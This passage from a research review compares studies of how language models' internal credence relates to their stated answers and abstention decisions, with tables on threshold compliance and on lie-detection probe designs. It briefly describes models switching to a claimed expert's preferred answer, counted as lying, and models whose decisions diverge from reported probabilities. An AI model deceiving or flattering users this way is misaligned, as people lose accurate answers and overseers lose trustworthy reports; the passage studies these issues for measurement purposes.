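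Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested the link between confidence and abstention, though mostly without stated thresholds. They measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. The first measurement predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other predictors they tried. GPT-4o abstained about half the time at 77% confidence.

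Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B along a confidence direction. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. This shows that the direction affects the decision to abstain, but not that it represents credence. They built the direction from questions on which the best answer was either much more probable or only slightly more probable than the abstention option, so it may partly represent a readiness to choose that option. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from the abstention option to the real answers, but this is very close to saying that the model abstains less.

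Stated thresholds had much less effect in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026), which tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so the break-even credence was again t. The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
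|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. A model with a fixed credence in its answer would never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one. Without the line, the models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did it on 40%.

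With the line, the models had useful information about their accuracy that they didn't use. P(True), recalibrated on the same set of questions, was above 0.5 for 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were correct. This is evidence against explaining the flat rate by a credence below 0.5 in nearly all the answers. Poor information about their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation either. When Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, they still barely responded to the threshold. Their average score was 0.037, where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

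These findings are compatible with the results for GPT-4o, because a model's confidence can affect which questions it declines even if the stated threshold has no effect. Model size and the wording of the instruction may also matter. Kumaran and colleagues' threshold instruction had almost no effect on Gemma until they tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

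Training might make models follow thresholds better, which is the aim of *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). Moon's own attempt was less successful. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold.

A test of use should therefore find the threshold at which the model stops answering each question and check whether steering moves it. It also needs a control in which the prompt fixes the probability, such as the chance of drawing a purple ball from an urn with known contents. If steering makes the model accept worse bets on the ball while its stated probability stays the same, steering has probably changed the model's willingness to take risks, not its credence.

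*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies a further check to the probabilities that models report. If a reported probability contains all the model's information about an outcome, then knowing the model's decision as well should not improve a prediction based on that probability. The same check works for a direction. Suppose a direction assigns a credence of 0.7 to many answers, and the model offers some of them and withholds the rest. If 85% of the offered answers are correct but only 50% of the withheld ones are, the model's decisions depend on information that the direction misses.

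### What existing studies leave out

When a study compares what a model believes with what it says, a prompt meant to change only the model's answer may also change its belief. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* asks a model exam questions, then repeats them with a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. It counts a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these cases. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model's credence may have changed along with its answer. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure that credence again after the user's remark.

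The next table compares the main studies with the four-factor design.

| Study | What it separates | What it leaves uncontrolled or doesn't vary |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Truth from text likelihood | Credence, which agrees with truth, and wording |
| Ji and colleagues | Firm from doubtful wording | Credence and question difficulty |
| Kumar and colleagues | Credence from truth | Text likelihood, which changes with credence, and wording |
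| *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* | What a character believes from truth | Text likelihood and coherence |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | The model's first answer from its later one | Changes in credence, and wording |
| *The Truth Was Never Gone* | Truth from the required answer | Credence, because the prompt states the fact |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Confidence from question difficulty | Readiness to abstain, and wording |
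| Lu | Truth from the model's judgement, adjusting for text likelihood | Wording |

Lu's data would need the fewest additions. Researchers could put a sentence expressing confidence or doubt before each answer, measure the model's credence again in several ways, and score the new versions with the directions Lu already fitted. They could then estimate all four effects on the same answers.
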